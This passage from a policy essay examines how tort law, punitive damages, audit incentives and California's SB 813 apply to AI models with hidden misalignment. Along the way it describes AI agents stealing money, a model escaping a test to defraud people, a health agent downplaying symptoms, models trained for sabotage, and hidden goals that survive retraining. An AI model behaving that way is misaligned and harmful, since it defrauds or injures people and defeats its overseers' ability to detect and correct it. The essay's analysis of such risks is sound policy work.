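*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is probably the largest obstacle for Weil. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about other smokers in Oregon. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't parties to the case. The jury may consider the danger to others only when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was.

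Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court let a $10 million punitive award stand although the plaintiff had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's fraud could have cost the plaintiff millions if it had succeeded. But the Court explained in *Williams* that the potential harm in such cases is harm to the plaintiff. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to $80 billion in harm if a jury counts everybody, but only $10 if it counts the plaintiff alone.

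### What a statute could change

A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, because statutes override judge-made law. It could also write a formula into the law, which judges are unlikely to do themselves, and announce the new damages before any developer had to pay them. Weil thinks this would be valuable even if only one state did it.

He also thinks a statute could meet part of the constitutional objection, since the limits are partly meant to give companies fair warning of what they may have to pay. Large civil penalties for creating catastrophic risks would help too, because courts applying *Gore* compare punitive awards with such penalties. That comparison currently favors developers, since California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation.

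*Williams* is harder to get around. The Supreme Court was worried that a defendant can't defend itself against the claims of strangers who aren't in court. A legislature could give the developer a full hearing on how large the risk was, but the Court might still treat the award as punishment for harm to strangers. A state law would also have to contend with *Gore* and *State Farm*, which restrict a state's power to punish conduct in other states. Most potential victims of a global catastrophe would live outside the state, so a federal statute would be safer.

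Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most objections come from people who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks or that legislators would adopt his proposals. Some legislators may prefer the simpler strict liability rule in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, although it would add no incentive to prevent harm too large for a developer to pay for.

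### Who should receive the money

The data center's owner lost $10 million and would receive an extra $50 billion. Encarnacion (2022) argues that not all punitive damages are windfalls, but treats the part meant to deter extreme misconduct as one. The law could give that money to someone else. Several states have split-recovery statutes that take a share of punitive awards, and in *Williams*, Oregon law sent 60% of the award to a fund for crime victims. If plaintiffs kept the whole amount, people would also have a reason to expose themselves to small harms from dangerous models.

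A defendant's conduct often injures people who never come to court. Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, proposes that some punitive damages compensate society for those injuries instead of punishing the defendant. If the accounting agent had stolen from 40 other suppliers who never sued, the timber supplier's case could produce money for them too. Calling the award compensation might also make it easier to defend under the limits on punishment.

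Societal damages suit a hidden flaw that causes many small harms, such as the health agent's tendency to play down symptoms. They fit Weil's main concern less well, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to compensate. He suggests that a statute could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, to reduce the risk the developer had imposed on everyone.

But diverting the money can weaken deterrence. Suppose the law sends 99% of the $50 billion to a fund and leaves the plaintiff $500 million. If the developer settles for $1 billion before trial, both sides do better than they would in court, and the fund gets nothing. The developer's expected payment drops from $500 million to $10 million. A statute could prevent this by requiring the fund's consent to any settlement.

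Giving the state a share of punitive damages could also let a developer challenge a $50 billion award as an excessive fine. In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on excessive fines does not limit punitive damages in a private lawsuit if the government did not bring the case and has no right to a share of the damages. It did not decide whether the ban applies when the government does have such a right.

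## What liability does to the search for hidden flaws

To win punitive damages under current law, a plaintiff has to show what the developer knew, and the best evidence is often the developer's own test results. A developer that looks for a hidden flaw may therefore create the evidence that loses it the case. Plaintiffs can usually use such results against the developer, but the earlier example, in which a developer would pay up to $20 million to learn whether an alignment program worked, assumed that nobody could.

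### What a test record is worth

Ramakrishnan describes how liability can both encourage and discourage developers from looking for hidden flaws. A developer that investigates its model can show a jury that it was careful, and it may find a flaw in time to fix it. But its records can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew about the risk. Even without lawsuits, some companies would rather not look, because bad results hurt their reputation.

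Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw that will do $100 million of harm. If the developer never looks for the flaw, victims have a 30% chance of winning compensation, so the developer expects to pay $3 million. An audit would have a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the audit misses it, the developer still looks careful, and the victims' chance of winning falls to 20%. If the audit finds it, the developer tries to remove it and then releases the model. If the fix fails, the victims have a 90% chance of winning, and punitive damages double their award.

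| Chance that the fix works | Harm the audit prevents, on average | Expected damages with the audit | Compared with never looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million | $1 million | $2 million less |
| 90% | $4.5 million | $1.9 million | $1.1 million less |
| 80% | $4 million | $2.8 million | $0.2 million less |
| 70% | $3.5 million | $3.7 million | $0.7 million more |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $5.5 million | $2.5 million more |

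If the fix works less than about 78% of the time, the audit costs the developer more in damages than it saves, even if the audit is free. This is a particular problem for hidden misalignment, because retraining does not reliably remove it. The developer could instead hold the model back and lose the revenue, but it would not face that choice if it had never run the audit.

In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies that deploy autonomous systems to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable. A developer can follow this advice by keeping careful records of the standard tests, which its model will probably pass, while skipping the open-ended search that might turn up a problem it can't fix. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law can lead companies to reduce their exposure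 to lawsuits instead of the risk of harm.

### Lessons from toxic substances

Ramakrishnan draws on research on toxic substances, including two law review articles from 1997, Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* and Berger's *Eliminating General Causation*. A worker with cancer who sues a chemical company must prove that the chemical can cause that kind of cancer. If nobody has studied the chemical, the worker may have no proof, so the company gains by not studying it. Berger explains why a company may rationally decide not to test its products or disclose what it finds. She would no longer require plaintiffs to prove that a substance can cause their disease.

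The asbestos industry's record fits this pattern. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker sued the manufacturers whose products he had handled for decades. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against them and said that a manufacturer has a duty to test its products and must test more thoroughly when the danger is greater.

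Borel could rely on independent doctors who had examined insulation workers and published their findings in the 1960s. The victim of a hidden flaw in an AI model may have no such help, because independent researchers usually can't examine a closed model as thoroughly as its developer can. An AI developer therefore gains more from staying ignorant than an asbestos company did.

Regulators reduce this gain in other industries. The US Environmental Protection Agency can order companies to test chemicals, and the federal traffic safety agency can investigate cars and require recalls. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face no comparable regulation, so their self-interest probably weighs more heavily against testing. He accepts that they aren't driven entirely by narrow self-interest, but thinks it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

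Developers sometimes search harder than this argument predicts. Anthropic tested its auditors on models it had trained to commit sabotage, and OpenAI gave outside researchers its agents' transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face, although the attack was already public.

### Releasing a model that victims can't trace

A developer can also affect the evidence by choosing how to release a model. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer is deciding whether to publish its model's weights. Publishing them makes it more likely that somebody will use the model for a cyberattack, but it also leaves the developer with no logs that could help victims prove which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release.

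The next table applies invented numbers to his example. An attack would cause $1 billion in harm, and its probability is 1% if the developer hosts the model and 3% if it publishes the weights. Under negligence, the jury always excuses the hosted release and finds the open release careless half the time.

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 million | $30 million |
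| Chance that victims can prove which model it was | 80% | 10% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $8 million | $3 million |
| Expected damages under negligence | 0 | $1.5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves $5 million by publishing the weights, even though that triples the expected harm. Under negligence, it prefers to host the model because a careful choice protects it in court. This preference depends on the protection being fairly reliable. If the jury found the hosted release careless half the time too, the developer would expect to pay $4 million for it and would publish the weights instead.

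The liability rule also affects whether the developer runs an audit. In 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested strict liability for certain risks as one way to stop companies from avoiding records. Ramakrishnan now considers this a partial solution at most, because evidence that a developer behaved badly still leads to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. He also thinks strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer, since the victim needs little else to win.

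Whether he is right depends on how much victims can prove without the developer's records. In the audit example, suppose that under strict liability victims would have a 70% chance of winning if the developer had found nothing, whether or not it had run the audit. The developer would then probably have to pay for an undiscovered flaw anyway, so the audit would reduce its damages if the fix worked more than 61% of the time, a lower threshold than under negligence. But if, without the developer's records, victims had only a 10% chance of proving what the model did, the fix would have to work more than 94% of the time. Ramakrishnan concludes that the incentive is worse under strict liability in one respect and worse under negligence in another.

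### What lawsuits bring to light

Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that a negligence rule is valuable because plaintiffs who have to prove fault investigate the company. Ramakrishnan, who cites their article, adds that private lawsuits have helped prompt car recalls.

In another example from the asbestos industry, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan wrote in 1935 to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, a fellow manufacturer, that the less said about asbestos, the better off they were. The letter became public in the 1970s, after workers' lawyers obtained Raybestos-Manhattan's papers.

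Lawsuits against AI developers have started to do something similar. The Raines alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's testing. A later complaint by First County Bank also alleged that Microsoft knew OpenAI had cut the testing short but approved the release anyway, through a safety board the two companies shared. OpenAI disputes the Raines' allegations.

The complaints also suggest that it is hard for a company to hide a decision not to look for flaws. If it skips a test, there may still be messages from employees who wanted to run it, and a jury may dislike those messages as much as a bad test result. This risk discourages skipping tests most when someone inside the company knows which test is missing, but it is possible that nobody has thought of the test that would expose a hidden disposition.

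A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write fewer of the documents that the lawsuit could reveal. The public may not see the documents that do get written because, as Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, very few tort cases reach a trial.

### Ways to make looking worthwhile

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or disclose. A developer that lost a lawsuit over an incident it had not discovered and disclosed to the public or the government would owe more than compensation. In a milder version, it would owe more only if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Either version would encourage the kind of monitoring that helped OpenAI identify its own agents in July.

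The proposal's weakness is that someone still has to sue and win. Suppose a developer learns that its agents have taken $10 million from strangers, and believes there is a 5% chance that anyone else will find out. Disclosing the thefts would cost it $10 million, while saying nothing has an expected cost of $500,000. Total damages would have to reach $200 million for silence to cost as much as disclosure. The extra damages would then be 19 times the compensation, and courts rarely allow punitive awards above nine times. The proposal also covers only incidents that have already hurt someone, so it gives developers just an indirect reason to look for flaws that have not yet done harm.

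He also proposes extra damages if the developer had not regularly employed competent and credibly independent outsiders to investigate risks of the relevant kind. A court can check this much more easily than it can judge how hard the developer's own staff looked. But a developer could hire the evaluator least likely to find anything, and many evaluators have the same ties to developers that can make expert witnesses hard to find. Plaintiffs could also obtain the evaluator's report, which gives the developer another reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

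Ramakrishnan proposes that, after certain catastrophes, directors be personally liable for having failed to hire such evaluators. This liability would fall on the people who decide whether to look for hidden flaws. Its advantage over punitive damages is that directors would be liable for failing to commission an investigation rather than for what one found, so they would lose a reason to stay ignorant. But the threat applies only after a catastrophe, and a director could escape it by commissioning a shallow review every year.

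A legislature could instead keep test results out of court. Federal law already bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, and a 2005 statute protects certain reports that hospitals make to improve patient safety. In the audit example, this protection would make the audit worthwhile for the developer no matter how unreliable the fix was, because victims would have the same 30% chance of winning after a failed fix as they would without an audit.

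The developer would also have less reason to act on the results. If it found the flaw and released the model unchanged, it would expect to pay no more than a developer that had never known about the flaw. Victims would lose the evidence they most need. A developer might also label ordinary internal discussion as protected testing. A narrower rule could protect only results that the developer promptly reported to a regulator, and the regulator would need the power to stop the release.

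Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a milder rule. Legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, and specify that doing so counts as evidence of reasonable care. Developers would then gain something from investigating, whatever they found. But a thin investigation might count as much as a thorough one, and a plaintiff could still use the findings against them.

The option most generous to developers is a legal defense for those that pass an outside review. Ball proposes that government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. He would not extend this protection to every harm, and writes that OpenAI could and likely should face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people online.

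That limit matters because a defense covering hidden misalignment would remove the incentive where it is most needed. In the earlier example, a developer could either buy a published test report or make an unrecorded change in training that prevented far more harm. If the report guaranteed immunity, the developer would have no financial reason to make the change. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that such defenses can keep safety practices from improving, since developers gain little by going beyond the standard.

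### What California's SB 813 changes

As introduced in 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 would have given certified developers a defense of this kind, an affirmative defense against certain civil claims that the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored the bill. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 does not include the defense.

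The law, which takes effect on January 1 according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating independent verification organizations. These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, and its last section deals with liability:

- A developer is not liable solely because it failed to meet a standard under the law.
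- No developer has to hire one of these auditors or undergo an audit.
- In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

The last rule lets a developer tell the jury about its audit, but passing the audit does not let it avoid a trial. A court would probably have admitted that evidence anyway, so the change is small. The law refers to the fact that somebody performed an audit and does not keep the findings from plaintiffs, so the timber supplier could still ask for the report on the accounting agent and use whatever it contained. The developer would fear bad results about as much as before.

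The audits may not address hidden misalignment in any case. The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that the developer follows its published safety framework without testing whether the model steals. The law forbids auditors from accepting payment that depends on the results, but they may still hope that a satisfied developer will hire them again.

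A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Neither the registry nor SB 813 requires audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), reports that several California bills would have required independent AI audits, but none had become law with that requirement. Industry groups had objected that AI auditing barely existed and lacked agreed standards.

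The Illinois legislature went further by passing SB 315, which would require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. The governor had signaled by July that he would sign it. That audit, too, would check compliance with the developer's own safety framework, but the developer couldn't decline it to avoid bad news.

### How central liability should be

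The disagreement about liability is narrower for hidden misalignment than for misuse. Weil, Ball, and Ramakrishnan and his 2024 co-authors would all allow lawsuits over a model that escaped and stole. They disagree about whether the threat of such lawsuits should be developers' main incentive to be careful.

Weil wants liability at the center, with other policies filling the gaps, partly because a jury can learn from how a particular system failed, while a regulator has to estimate risks before anything goes wrong. He also rejects the nuclear industry as a model, because engineers know how to make reactors safe, so a regulator can require it, but nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe.

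His proposal for punitive damages would partly deal with deliberate ignorance. The award would take into account what the developer should have known, so skipping a test that a reasonable developer would have run would not lower it. However, the jury would have to guess what the missing test would have found.

Weil concedes that liability has other gaps. It works badly against developers in countries that won't enforce US judgments, and it might fail if governments took over AI development. He also thinks direct regulation of open release may be justified, because liability can't address the harm that results when publishing a model's weights leads rivals to rush.

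Ball thinks tort law suits many harms from AI in the wider economy but is a poor way to govern the development of the most advanced models. He cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. Similar injuries can also lead to very different awards. He doubts a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and hopes competing private bodies would try different approaches to safety.

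Competition could also favor the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would have to work especially well for hidden flaws, because a lenient certifier and a strict one would give the same certificate to a model whose flaw neither had found. Years might pass before anybody could tell which certifier was lenient.

Van der Merwe and colleagues see liability as a way to fill the gap until lawmakers pass proper regulation, and as a supplement to regulation afterwards. They think it has advantages over a regulator, because a company would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one agency, and because courts can adapt to new technology case by case.

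Ramakrishnan's position has changed the most. In a 2024 newspaper article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, he argued that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article, he says they are now emerging and calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", mainly because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Other industries have the same problem, but he finds it more troubling in AI, where the companies that build the most advanced models also employ most of the people who could discover what is wrong with them. He wants laws that require developers to investigate and that give independent parties the power to make sure they do.

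The Assembly committee's analysis describes a proposal of this kind that Anthropic published in June 2026. Independent evaluators would get access to a developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and could publish their disagreements with the developer. Weil's objection that regulators can require only methods that already exist is weaker here, because an access rule doesn't have to specify how the evaluators should search.

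A duty to investigate would require developers to search for hidden goals, but a regulator would struggle to tell a determined search from a half-hearted one. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider liability especially valuable where regulators find compliance hard to verify. If a half-hearted search missed a flaw that later caused harm, the victims could use the breach of duty as evidence of negligence, and the developer would owe damages as well as a penalty.
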